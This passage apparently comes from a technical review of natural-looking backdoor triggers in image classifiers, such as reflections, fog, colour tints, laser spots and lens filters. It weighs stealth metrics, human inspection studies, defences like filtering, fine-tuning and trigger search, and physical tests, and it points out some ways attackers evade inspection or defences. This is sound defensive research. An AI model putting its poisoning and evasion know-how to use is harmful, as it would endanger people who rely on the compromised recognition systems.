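PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. Changing every pixel by one level gives a PSNR of 48 dB, and changing every pixel by ten levels gives 28 dB.

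The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same place in both images, x and y:

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

Here μ is the average pixel value in a window and σ² is the variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σ_xy is high when both windows get lighter and darker in the same places, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 when the images are identical.

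Liu and colleagues computed these scores for 4,772 images of German signs, before and after adding a simulated reflection. Their mixture of sharp, blurred and doubled reflections had an average SSIM of 0.828 and an average PSNR of 24.98 dB. Images with blurred reflections were closest to the originals, at 0.896 and 27.45 dB, and those with doubled reflections were furthest, at 0.786 and 23.01 dB. A PSNR of 25 dB corresponds to a typical difference of about 14 levels per pixel, which most people would notice if they could switch between the two images. Refool's reflections are therefore visible, and inspectors will miss them only if they accept them as ordinary.

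Liu and colleagues present the closeness of their altered images to the originals as evidence of stealth. On 500 images of Chinese signs, the average mean squared error (MSE) was 75.30 for reflections, 201.55 for a rival attack that adds wavy stripes and 273.73 for another that adds computed noise. The rivals' figures are what we would expect from their settings. The stripes are a sine wave with an amplitude of 20 levels, which gives an MSE of 20²/2 = 200. The noise changes each pixel by at most 16 levels, which gives an MSE of at most 16² = 256. The noise attack also puts a pattern in the corner, which adds a little more.

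The figure for reflections is harder to explain. On the German signs, Liu and colleagues report an MSE of 73.44, but their average PSNR of 24.98 dB implies an average MSE of at least 207, about the same as for the stripes. Under the formula for adding reflections, a sharp reflection of medium intensity brightens the image by about 26 levels on average, which alone would give an MSE of roughly 670. Either the composites were much fainter than the formula would make them or some of the scores are wrong. Refool's lead over its rivals on this measure is therefore weak evidence.

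### Why the scores do not measure suspicion

Even correct scores would not measure how suspicious an image looks, because they measure its difference from an original that the inspector does not have. Suppose someone pastes a white square 10 pixels wide onto a mid-grey area of a picture 224 pixels wide. The MSE is 33, the PSNR is 33 dB and the SSIM is about 0.99. By all three scores, this picture is closer to its original than Refool's composites are to theirs, but an inspector would spot the square at once.

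Real fog has the opposite problem. If a dark hedge has an average pixel value of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fog with a brightness of 0.9 lets half of the hedge's light through, the PSNR between a clear photograph and a foggy one is about 10 dB and the SSIM is about 0.65. These scores are very poor, even though the foggy photograph is genuine and nobody would question it.

Jiang and colleagues used such scores to limit their colour shift. They argue that a defender who has never seen the original cannot notice a shift of the whole picture, and that people recognise objects more by shape than by colour. Both arguments are plausible, but the main paper supports them with example pictures and reports no user study. The limits may also be stricter than necessary, since they would rule out strong evening light that people would readily accept.

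Similarity scores can still predict whether people will spot a foreign pattern. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) studied backdoors in data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The researchers asked 25 people to pick the altered image out of four, and the results agreed with SSIM, a similarity score. Only one person found the best-hidden trigger, though about six would have done so by guessing. These triggers had no innocent explanation, so anyone who saw one had reason to be suspicious.

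### Tests with people

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, ran what seems to be the only published human test that includes reflection triggers. They took 25 images of German signs, made an altered copy of each with software, and mixed the copies with the originals. They then explained the attack to 40 people and asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They repeated the test for five triggers:

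| Trigger | Altered images that people accepted | Genuine images that people rejected | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended second image | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Wavy stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

People caught nearly 98% of the reflections. Nguyen and Tran conclude that reflection triggers are unnatural and easy to spot, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that they look like natural reflections.

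The test supports only the second half of that conclusion. Participants knew that a reflection was the sign of an attack, so they had reason to reject any picture with one, however natural it looked. The set also contained the original of every altered image, which made comparison easy. An inspector checking a dataset has neither advantage. The 13.1% error rate on genuine images is the highest of the four older triggers, perhaps because ordinary photographs contain things that look like faint reflections.

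A better test of a natural trigger would compare it with real examples. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) did this for objects. The researchers used an image generator to put harnesses on dogs, and mixed ten of these pictures with ten photographs of dogs in real harnesses. Forty people, who had also received an explanation of the attack, accepted 58.5% of the generated pictures and rejected 44.0% of the real ones. Their overall error rate was 51.3%, no better than guessing. It was only 1.1% when the researchers tested wavy stripes against ordinary photographs.

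An equivalent test for reflections would mix composites with photographs taken through real glass. Nobody seems to have published such a test for reflections, rain or fog. Mohamed and Huang had people compare fog images, but only to choose between two simulations.

*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) tested another kind of natural trigger, features such as an unusually wide smile on a computer-generated face. In a user study, 22 participants flagged 9% to 14% of the images with these triggers, compared with 2% of clean images and 77% of images with stripes. They also flagged 89% of images with a computed perturbation that was supposed to be invisible. All the percentages are multiples of 1/44, so each person probably judged only two images per method, and the natural triggers differ by only one or two answers.

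The most surprising result in the face study is that people accepted faces with an ordinary patch, a white square in the corner, in 39% of the answers. Nothing in the study's description indicates that participants were told about the triggers, so some may not have known that a square mattered. Telling people what to look for could make a large difference, but most people who sort training images haven't been told.

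Some changes are too small for people to see even when they are looking for them. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who knew the typical signs of a backdoor tried to pick the altered image out of five. They chose the wrong image about 80% of the time, as they would have by guessing.

### Errors in shadows and reflections

Composites often contain physical errors that could expose them to an inspector, such as reflections that are too strong over bright areas, but most people are bad at seeing these errors. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019), in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, showed 102 people four computer-generated street scenes each. In half of the scenes, the researchers had replaced one lamppost's shadow with one cast by the sun in a different position. They pointed out the lamppost, explained that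 the scene had a single light source, and set no time limit.

People classified 61% of the scenes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the wrong ones. They were no more accurate when they felt confident than when they hesitated. Frequent video-game players had about twice the odds of catching a wrong shadow, though the estimate is very uncertain (between 1.04 and 3.72 times). Across seven experiments on shadows and reflections, detection improved as the errors grew but remained poor.

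Very large errors are easier to notice. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* describes an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo with simple geometric objects. People caught nearly every scene whose shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the error was subtle. According to *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (2015), earlier researchers found that people can easily pick out a wrongly lit object among a few others, but not in a complicated scene.

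A reflection over the whole frame gives an inspector even fewer clues than a lamppost does. The picture does not show where the glass was or what stood behind the camera, so the inspector often has no geometry to check. The remaining errors are in brightness and contrast, and these experiments give little reason to expect people to notice them.

### Correct labels

An inspector who sees nothing wrong with a picture may still notice that its label is wrong. Nightingale and colleagues describe a study in which people judged news photographs largely by their source and the accompanying story, and rarely mentioned lighting or shadows. The label on a training image gives an inspector context, much as the story does for a news photograph.

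An inspector can catch dirty-label poisoning whatever the trigger looks like, because spotting a wrong label requires no knowledge of backdoors. Jiang and colleagues use dirty labels, so their subtle colour shift gives the attack little protection during training. They require the images to pass human inspection only at test time, when no label is attached.

Refool's composites have correct labels, which probably helps them pass inspection more than their appearance does. Someone checking labels sees a stop sign with a faint reflection, confirms the label, and moves on. But correct labels also make an attack less effective, as *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) confirms. Attackers make up for this by altering a large share of the target class, which leaves a pattern an inspector can find by counting.

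### Checking a random sample

Few inspectors look at every image in a large dataset. Liu and colleagues altered 151 of the 4,772 German sign images, or 3.16%. If an inspector draws 50 images at random, the chance that none of them is altered is

(1 − 0.0316)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.20

The inspector would need to check 94 images to reduce the chance of missing every altered image to 5%. In the face dataset, where 0.57% of all images were poisoned, a sample of 50 would contain no altered images 75% of the time, and the inspector would need about 525 images to reach 5%.

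These numbers are based on the assumption that an inspector will recognize any altered image in the sample. That is reasonable for a yellow square or a wrong label, because one such image is enough to arouse suspicion. It is less reasonable for reflections, because a sample of 50 German signs would contain one or two altered images on average, and one or two reflections in 50 photographs are not unusual.

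Checking the whole set would not solve this problem. Suppose an inspector matches the participants in Nguyen and Tran's test, who caught 97.7% of the reflections and wrongly rejected 13.1% of the genuine images. The inspector would flag about 148 altered images and 605 clean ones, so only one flagged image in five would be altered. Throwing out all 753 would remove most of the altered images, but also 13% of the clean ones.

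### Counting by class

Counting the reflections in each class is much more effective. On the German signs, the target class had about 755 images, 151 of them with an added reflection. If 1% of ordinary sign photographs contained a visible reflection, the class would be expected to have 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The actual number is about 20 times as high. Even if the natural rate were 10%, the expected number would be only about 76, with a standard deviation of 8.

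An inspector could sample each class rather than look at every image. In a sample of 50 images from each of the 13 classes, 650 in total, the target class would have about ten reflections on average and each other class about 0.5. If the inspector investigates any class with four or more reflections, there is a more than 99% chance of flagging the target class and about a 2% chance of flagging at least one clean class.

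This assumes that the inspector recognises every reflection and never imagines one. At the error rates from the human test, the inspector would flag about 30% of the target class and 13% of every other class. A sample of 50 images per class might leave some doubt, but checking the entire class would remove it, since the inspector would flag about 227 images instead of the expected 99.

The natural rate of 1% is only an assumption, and real reflections do not occur independently. Someone who photographs a hundred signs of one kind through a dirty windscreen could accidentally produce a similar excess. A high count is therefore a reason to find out where the images came from, and comparing the class's rate with those of other classes is a better guide than a fixed threshold.

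An attacker can't easily hide the imbalance. Adding reflections to correctly labelled images in other classes would even out the counts, but it would also teach the network not to associate reflections with the target class. Altering fewer images would make the excess smaller but weaken the backdoor. The attacker's best option may be to target a class that people often photograph through glass, such as aquarium fish or shop displays, because inspectors would expect many reflections there.

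The method also requires the inspector to know what to count. Someone counting reflections would miss an excess of foggy pictures or a slight warm tint. A tint is especially difficult because it varies continuously, so the inspector would have to compare average colours between classes instead of counting pictures.

### Effects that do not fit the scene

An innocent explanation for a reflection has to suit the picture. A window reflection makes sense in a photograph of a shop or a museum case, but not in one of a diver underwater or a hiker on a mountain path. In a photograph of a road sign, the most likely explanation is a windscreen, which would usually reflect the dashboard or the sky. Liu and colleagues chose Refool's reflections without checking whether they suited the scene.

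Inspectors can also spot a composite by viewing the images in order. The German sign dataset comes from video and contains many frames of each physical sign. A real reflection would normally last for several frames and change gradually. Refool picks a random reflection for each altered image, so consecutive frames might show a bicycle, then nothing, then a bird.

Researchers who added harnesses to pictures of dogs faced the same problem. They asked a language model to suggest objects that would look natural in the dataset, then had a second model check each generated picture. They could not find an object that suited every image in a dataset of both animals and vehicles. Red flowers looked unrealistic on some vehicles, and a collar made no sense on any of them, so they used the collar only on animals. An attacker who uses reflections could similarly alter only pictures in which glass is plausible,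 but might then have too few images to plant the backdoor.

Fog and changes of light suit almost any outdoor scene and, unlike reflections, need no glass, so they are easier to explain within a single picture. They may still conflict with the picture's recorded date and time. In 2016 a couple claimed to have climbed Mount Everest and offered photographs stamped 6.25 am, but the shadows were more consistent with a time closer to noon. The Nepalese government concluded that they had faked the pictures and banned them from mountaineering in the country for ten years. If a dataset keeps dates and locations, an inspector can compare a foggy picture with weather records or with other photographs taken at the same place on the same day.

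## What automated checks and restoration filters catch

Software can check far more images than a person can, and can also examine the finished model. But Guo and colleagues warn in their overview that each defence targets a specific class of attacks and usually works well only under the conditions its designers assumed. Many older defences rely on the trigger being a small pattern that looks the same in every image. Abbasi and colleagues note that these tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that vary between images, as Refool's reflections do.

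Restoration filters also offer a defence specific to natural triggers. These programs, developed for other purposes, remove reflections, rain or haze from photographs. If a filter removes the reflections from the training images, the network should have no trigger left to learn. All tests of this defence and the others below used composites.

### Removing reflections before training

A reflection filter splits a photograph into a background and a reflection, then keeps the background. The split is only an estimate, because each pixel records the sum of the two layers and many pairs of values give the same sum.

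Liu and colleagues assumed a defender who already knows that the trigger is a reflection. They ran the filter from *Single Image Reflection Separation with Perceptual Losses* (2018) on the poisoned training data, retrained the network and measured the attack again:

| Dataset | Success rate before filtering | Success rate after filtering | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 91.67% | 85.01% | 93% |
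| Belgian signs | 85.70% | 77.78% | 91% |
| Chinese signs | 91.70% | 83.09% | 91% |
| Faces | 81.30% | 68.42% | 84% |
| Objects | 82.11% | 36.93% | 45% |
| Objects, with a DenseNet | 75.16% | 28.07% | 37% |

The filter barely weakened the attack on road signs but cut its success on objects by more than half. Liu and colleagues attribute the result on signs to the variety of the reflections, since the rival attacks use fixed patterns that are easier to remove. They suspect that the object pictures contain a lot of natural noise, which makes every kind of trigger easier to remove. They suggest that an attacker could compensate with stronger reflections.

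They report no measurements of noise, and their results for the rival attacks do not fit this explanation. After removal, the clean-label attack with computed noise kept 32% of its success on objects, compared with 18% on the Belgian and Chinese signs. The wavy stripes kept 13% on objects, 2% on the Belgian signs and 11% on the Chinese ones. If the object pictures made every trigger easier to remove, these attacks should have kept less of their success there than on the signs.

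The filter may work better on ordinary photographs of objects than on tightly cropped signs and faces. Liu and colleagues do not report how much of each reflection the filter removed, so we can't tell whether the backdoor on the signs survived despite good filtering or because the filter left most of the reflections in place.

Some of the drop may also come from a change in which images were counted. BadNets fell to 0.75% on the Belgian signs, far below what a network would score just by recognising the target class, so the figures after filtering probably exclude images of that class. The earlier figures probably include them, but this difference accounts for only about three to five points of Refool's drop on objects.

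Even a fairly good filter might leave enough of the trigger for a model to learn. If it removes three quarters of a sharp reflection with an intensity of 0.2, the remaining 0.05 matches the faintest intensity that Refool uses in training. Unfiltered test images would still contain the reflection at full strength, and several of the attacks described earlier worked best with a faint trigger in training and a stronger one at test time. A defender should therefore also filter images before classification. It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues did so. They describe filtering the training data, but the same 85.01% for the German signs also appears in a list of methods that they mostly applied to test images.

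These results come from one 2018 filter. More recent work, such as *Dereflection Any Image* (2025) and *CLEAR* (2026), accounts more closely for how real glass behaves. A newer filter might remove much more of the reflection, but it might also work poorly on Refool's composites, which add stored pixel values instead of light.

A filter that cleans images poorly could still help expose the attack. The defender could keep the reflection that the filter extracts from each training image and compare the average reflection strength between classes, which would automate the counting by class described in the previous section.

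### Undoing fog and colour shifts

To remove fog, a program can rearrange Koschmieder's law:

J = A + (I − A)/t

A dehazing filter has to estimate the brightness of the fog, A, and the share of light that gets through, t. It divides any error in the foggy pixel I by t, which, with a visibility of 150 metres, multiplies the error by 1.2 for an object 10 metres away and by about 7 for one at 100 metres. Distant parts of the restored picture therefore become noisy, and a network could learn that noise as a replacement trigger if most of the dehazed pictures belonged to the target class.

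A dehazing filter based on this law would probably work better on composites, which usually follow it exactly, than on patchy real fog. Success on composites would therefore be weak evidence that the filter could stop a backdoor triggered by real fog.

The uniform colour shift used by Jiang and colleagues is much easier to undo. If the defender subtracts each picture's average colour from all its pixels, a shift t cancels out whatever its direction:

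(p + t) − average(p + t) = p − average(p)

Subtracting each image's average colour can remove a trigger that shifts every pixel's colour by the same amount. This works only in the colour space that the attacker used, and it fails for pixels that the shift pushed past the maximum or minimum value. The network also loses any useful information in the average colour. Subtraction would not undo a real change in lighting, because that does not shift every pixel equally.

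### General image clean-up

Liu and colleagues also tried several methods that require no knowledge of the trigger. They captioned the results as coming from the Chinese signs, but the starting figures, 86.30% clean accuracy and a 91.67% success rate, are those for the German signs.

| Method | What it does | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.30% | 91.67% |
| Image quilting | Rebuilds the picture from small pieces of clean pictures | 11.35% | 89.09% |
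| Total variation denoising | Smooths small variations but keeps strong edges | 85.43% | 89.84% |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | 86.57% | 90.98% |
| Pixel quantisation | Rounds pixel values to fewer levels | 86.30% | 91.01% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two pictures with blended labels | 87.79% | 87.08% |
| Reflection removal | Estimates the reflection and removes it | 86.41% | 85.01% |

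None of these methods helped much. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point, which fits the idea that reflections survive compression better in these larger images than in the tiny ones Jiang and colleagues tested.

More surprisingly, mixup lowered the success rate by less than five points. It trains the network on blends of two pictures, which look much like pictures with reflections, and splits each blend's label between the two pictures' classes. This should teach the network not to treat a faint second image as evidence of the target class. One reason for the small drop may be that Refool's reflections show everyday scenes, while mixup blends traffic signs with other traffic signs.

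### Repairing a trained model

A defender who has only the finished model can try to remove the backdoor by training it a little further on trusted clean images (fine-tuning). Liu and colleagues set aside 10% of the clean German sign data for this. The computed-noise attack's success rate fell from 78.3% to 20% after one pass over the data, and the stripe attack's fell from 73.0% to 25% after four. Refool's was still above 60% after 15 passes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reflections being a natural kind of feature, which clean training data does not erase as easily as an arbitrary pattern.

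However, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, at a very low learning rate of 0.0001, and left the layers that detect the reflection unchanged. *Neural Attention Distillation*, which attacked a smaller network with Refool, reports a much better result for ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered the attack's success rate from 95.16% to 14.38% with only 5% of the clean data. The training pictures were randomly cropped, flipped and partly covered, and the learning rate for the paper's own method started at 0.1, a thousand times Liu and colleagues' rate.

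Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, report the opposite. Their fine-tuning on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data left a reflection attack almost intact. They also tested the generator-based method behind the sunset trigger, which Cheng had helped to develop, though they describe the effect only in general terms and it may not have been a sunset. The table gives the attack success rates after each repair:

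| Repair | Refool, German signs, 5% clean data | Fixed reflection, CIFAR-10, 1% clean data | Generated effect, CIFAR-10, 1% clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.16% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 14.38% | 94.4% | 42.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 63.49% | not tested | not tested |
| Mode connectivity repair | 8.76% | not tested | not tested |
| Neural attention distillation | 3.18% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
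| Adversarial neuron pruning | not tested | 21.5% | 20.2% |
| Retraining with the recovered trigger | not tested | 13.6% | 14.2% |

The first column comes from *Neural Attention Distillation* and the other two from *BEAGLE*. All the repairs lowered clean accuracy, by 1.7 to 3.5 points in the first column and by 0.5 to 4.2 points in the others.

In *BEAGLE*, Cheng and colleagues used the same reflected picture throughout, unlike Refool, and poisoned 10% of the data. Their reflection was also much stronger than Refool's. On the German signs and on a set of faces, the altered pictures had a PSNR of about 13 to 14 dB, a typical difference of more than 50 levels per pixel, compared with 14 levels for Refool. This trigger is closer to the blended images of the early attacks than to a faint reflection in a window.

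The experiment does give some support to Liu and colleagues' explanation. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a fixed noise pattern from 100% to 0.5%, but left the reflection at 94.4%. A network trained on ordinary photographs has to detect the shapes in a reflected scene anyway, whereas nothing in clean images reinforces its detection of a particular noise pattern. The two triggers may also have differed in strength, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

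Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, because the backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest. In Liu and colleagues' test, removing 60% of the neurons in one late layer cut the computed-noise attack's success rate to 8.3%, while Refool's stayed much higher until 80% were gone. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-pruning left Refool with a success rate of 63.49%, but this poor result has little to do with reflections, since BadNets stayed at 99.73% and the blended pattern at 93.62%. The paper suggests that the small network had too few neurons in its last convolutional layer, so the same neurons handled both clean images and triggers.

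The other repairs change the whole network. Mode connectivity repair finds a path of high clean accuracy between two versions of the network's weights, then picks a point on the path where the backdoor is weak. Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons that cause the most errors when their weights are changed slightly.

Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network first and uses it as a teacher. It then trains the original network to respond to the same areas of each clean picture as the teacher. At each of several layers, it squares the responses of all the channels and adds them up to get a map A of the active areas. The training minimises

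L = L_class + β Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

where L_class is the ordinary classification error, A_T is the teacher's map and A_S is the original network's map. The researchers chose a different weight β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable. Even so, 3.18% is a very good result, and it contradicts the impression from the 2020 tests that reflection backdoors are especially hard to remove.

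### Searching a model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor without any poisoned images. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign all clean images to that class. It minimises

L(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), y) + σ Σ m

where t is a candidate trigger, y is the class and m is a mask that sets how strongly t replaces each pixel. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, that class is probably an attacker's target. Neural Cleanse expresses the difference as an anomaly index and reports a backdoor when the index is above 2. Liu and colleagues' poisoned models stayed below 2 on all five datasets.

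We would expect this from a trigger that covers the whole frame. An opaque square 10 pixels wide has a mask total of 100, while a reflection that contributes 20% of every pixel in a square picture 224 pixels wide has a total of about 10,000. The search therefore does not favour the reflection over other large changes, such as pasting in a recognisable object from the class. Refool also uses many different reflections, and no single t would match them all.

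Cheng and colleagues tried another scanner, ABS, which looks for a few suspicious neurons and searches for a trigger that strongly activates them. They gave it 30 clean and 30 poisoned models for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 it missed 20 of the models with the reflection backdoor, and on the German signs it missed 24. It wrongly flagged one clean model in each set.

They then used *BEAGLE* to narrow the search. It starts with a few images that a defender has already caught with the trigger in them and separates each one into a clean picture and a trigger. With a first guess at the trigger t and its strength m, it computes a rough clean picture from the altered image I:

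x = (I − m·t)/(1 − m)

An image generator turns this into a more realistic picture, which gives a better estimate of the trigger, and the cycle repeats. The recovered trigger also has to send other clean images to the target class, and the poisoned network has to classify the recovered picture correctly. In effect, the method is a reflection filter guided by the poisoned network.

The network classified all ten recovered pictures correctly on each of the three datasets with reflections. The recovered triggers worked on 97% to 98% of other images. When Cheng and colleagues restricted ABS to triggers with similar properties, it found all 30 poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and 26 of 30 on the German signs. It wrongly flagged four clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on the signs. For the generated effect on CIFAR-10, the number of missed models fell from 24 to 5.

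A defender can get these results only after seeing the attack. For each type of trigger, Cheng and colleagues used five other poisoned models, each with ten altered images and 100 clean ones. An attacker can also run *BEAGLE* first and train the model to ignore the trigger that *BEAGLE* recovers. This reduced the recovered reflection's success rate from 98% to 81%, but it cut the real trigger's from 99.1% to 85.0% because the two were similar.

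### Heat maps and frequency checks

Some defences use Grad-CAM heat maps to find the trigger within a picture. One of them, Februus, assumes that the trigger dominates the network's prediction, so it cuts out the area that contributed most and fills the gap with an image generator. This suits a small patch, but a reflection has no single area to cut out. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on faces, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the network misclassified every picture with a reflection even after Februus had processed it.

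A frequency check looks for fine patterns that are rare in photographs. The discrete cosine transform describes an N × N picture g as a sum of waves, with the strength of each wave proportional to

D(k, l) = Σ g(x, y)·cos[π(x + ½)k/N]·cos[π(y + ½)l/N]

High frequencies in an image represent fine detail, and a sharp-edged patch or computed noise adds fine detail that the original picture lacks. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports that earlier triggers left strong high-frequency traces in images from CIFAR-10, two road-sign datasets and a face dataset.

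Most natural triggers should leave weaker traces. If a reflected photograph is unrelated to the background and has a similar mix of coarse and fine detail, adding it at intensity α multiplies the average power at each frequency by about 1 + α². The increase is 4% at an intensity of 0.2 and 16% at 0.4, which is probably small compared with the differences between ordinary photographs. Blurring the reflection removes most of its fine detail. A uniform layer of fog lowers the power at every frequency by the same factor, except at D(0, 0), the picture's average, which also changes because fog adds a constant to every pixel.

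Rain triggers are a more promising target for this kind of check because their thin, bright streaks add a lot of fine detail in one direction. Wires, railings and real rain also do this, so a detector would need clean photographs with similar detail to learn to distinguish them from triggers.

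## Tests with real light, shadows and cameras

Refool's success rates of 75% to 92% all come from reflections that software added to finished photographs. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) point this out in an appendix to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* and say that whether the attack works in real settings still needs investigation. Researchers could answer much of this question with a grade 3 test, in which they would train on composites as before, photograph signs or faces through a real pane of glass, and count how often the network chooses the target class.

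Other groups have run similar tests with triggers that resemble natural effects to varying degrees. Their results range from near-complete success to failure and give some idea of what an attacker could expect from a real reflection or real fog.

### From composites to photographs

In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), Li, Wang and colleagues lit faces with a flickering lamp that leaves stripes in the picture. In *LaserGuider* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues shone laser spots on traffic signs. In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues placed coloured filters over a camera lens and, in a separate attack, imitated chipped paint on signs. Wu and colleagues tested their fluorescent ink on a real sign as well as on composite images. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning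 Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed people wearing ordinary objects, with no special light.

| Trigger | Grade of the photographed test | Success on composites | Success on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light stripes on faces | None, because nobody retrained the network | Up to 88% | 10% to 40% |
| Laser spot on signs | 3 | Not reported | 90.5% to 95.3% |
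| Coloured filter over the lens | 3 | 96.5% to 98.8% | 90.5% to 96.2% |
| Chipped paint on signs | 3 | 96.1% to 99.7% | 91.5% to 93.5% |
| Fluorescent ink on signs | 3 | About 97% | 90% to 100% close up, nothing beyond 2 metres by day |
| Six objects worn on the face | 4 | Not comparable | 81% to 100% |
| Earrings | 4 | Not comparable | 58% to 85% |

Attack success fell by only a few points between composites and photographs for the filter and the chipped paint, but by more than half for the light stripes. Some of these figures are less reliable than they look, and none of the triggers behaves quite like a reflection or fog.

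### Flickering light on faces

Many phone cameras read their sensor one row at a time. If a lamp switches on and off very quickly, some rows record it lit and others dark, so stripes cross the picture even though people in the room see steady light. Lamps of several colours that flicker at different times produce coloured stripes.

Li and colleagues used these stripes for a clean-label attack. The victim registers with a face-recognition system while lit by the lamp, so the database stores the striped photographs under the victim's own name. The attacker later stands under a similar lamp, hoping to be identified as the victim.

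In the simulated version, researchers retrained a network on faces with computer-generated stripes. An attack counted as successful if any of up to three tries worked. Coloured stripes succeeded 88.6% of the time on one set of faces and 86.0% on another, while single-colour stripes succeeded 76.6% and 72.9%, respectively.

The photographed version tested face verification, which works differently. A fixed network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, e, and the system accepts a person if

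‖e(a) − e(b)‖ < τ

where a is the new photograph, b is the stored one and τ is a threshold. If both photographs have similar stripes, both lists may shift in a similar direction and end up close together. Nobody retrains the network, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The tampering is in the stored photograph, and the model itself contains no hidden behaviour.

Five volunteers formed ten pairs, and the attack succeeded for 10% to 40% of the pairs, depending on the set-up. Without the flickering light, the systems never mistook one volunteer for another, so the stripes had an effect. But four successes in ten pairs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Allowing three tries also helps the attacker. If the tries were independent, a 40% success rate over three tries would correspond to 16% per try, and 88% to about 51%.

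Part of the gap between simulated and physical results may come from mixing two kinds of stripe. In simulated verification tests, coloured stripes succeeded 82% to 88% of the time and single-colour stripes 17% to 65%, so some of the lower physical results are unsurprising. Even so, the best physical result was far below the best simulated one.

This happened even though, when Li and colleagues photographed a white sheet under the lamp, the real stripes had almost the same colours and widths as the simulated ones. They offer several explanations. They had chosen the lamp's settings using a public collection of face photographs, which may not have suited other faces and rooms. Real sensors add noise, and the coloured bands did not fall in quite the same places as in the simulation. The phones also set exposure automatically, so the strength and width of the stripes could vary between pictures.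 In one set-up, the success rate also fell with distance, to 20% when the lamp was a metre from the phone, and the attack failed at 1.5 metres.

A bright real reflection can also cause a camera with automatic exposure to shorten its exposure, which darkens the scene behind the glass. Refool's simulated reflections leave that scene unchanged.

### Laser spots

*LaserGuider* describes a grade 3 test. Xu and colleagues drew coloured spots on 806 (5%) of 16,130 training pictures of Chinese traffic signs and relabelled them as "stop and yield" signs. They then took 676 photographs of real signs with a red, green or blue laser spot on them, from 5 to 30 metres away.

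They also avoided two common problems with success rates by removing genuine stop-and-yield signs from the test and by checking an unpoisoned network, which assigned none of the laser photographs to that class. The poisoned networks assigned 90.5% of the photographs with red spots to it, 93.2% of those with green and 95.3% of those with blue. Their accuracy on clean images stayed within a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's 96.8%.

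The researchers' first guess at how the drawn spots should look was much less successful, with fewer than 40% of the photographs triggering the backdoor. They then varied the spots' size, transparency, position and central brightness, trained a new network for each setting, and kept the settings that scored best on the same 676 photographs used for the final results.

Reusing the photographs inflates the results somewhat. The researchers compared 34 values of these settings for each colour on about 225 photographs, so choosing the best scores could add perhaps three or four points by luck, which is too little to explain a rise from under 40% to over 90%. The drawn spots are also tuned to one phone, three laser pointers and one set of streets, and only new photographs could show how well they work elsewhere. An attacker who could not photograph the real trigger in advance might get results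 closer to the first attempt.

The settings also worked on three other networks, with success rates between 70.7% and 99.5%, though again on the same photographs. Xu and colleagues also tried replacing 10 to 50 of the drawn spots in the training set with photographed ones, and the success rate fell. They suggest that drawn spots vary more in appearance. They replaced at most 6% of the poisoned pictures, so the test is weak evidence of how well a network would learn from real spots alone.

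A laser spot adds light to the scene, as a reflection does, and spots that were too bright or too dim often failed. In most other ways it is more like the yellow square in *BadNets*. Unlike a reflection, it has the advantages of being small, strongly coloured and simple in shape, and of looking much the same on every sign.

### Coloured filters and chipped paint

A filter over the lens is the closest of these triggers to a natural effect, because it tints the whole picture as evening light does. The study of such filters by Jiang and colleagues shares its first two authors with *Color Backdoor* and uses the same formula, a uniform colour shift. They tinted 5% of the training pictures, relabelled those pictures as the target class, and tested three real filters with two networks on German and Chinese signs.

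Success rates were 2 to 7 points lower on photographs than on composites. The drop is surprisingly small, given that the formula does not describe a filter very well. A filter can only remove light, and it removes more from a bright surface than from a dark one. The formula instead brightens the picture by adding up to 0.15 to each channel.

The paper does not report how many photographs the researchers took through the filters, so we can't tell how precise the rates are. The results table also lists the same four clean accuracies (91.40%, 91.08%, 90.81% and 90.75%) for one network on Chinese signs and a different network on German signs. Different networks trained on different data are very unlikely to match four times to the second decimal, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. The attack success rates beside them differ, but the probable error is a reason for some caution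 about the whole table.

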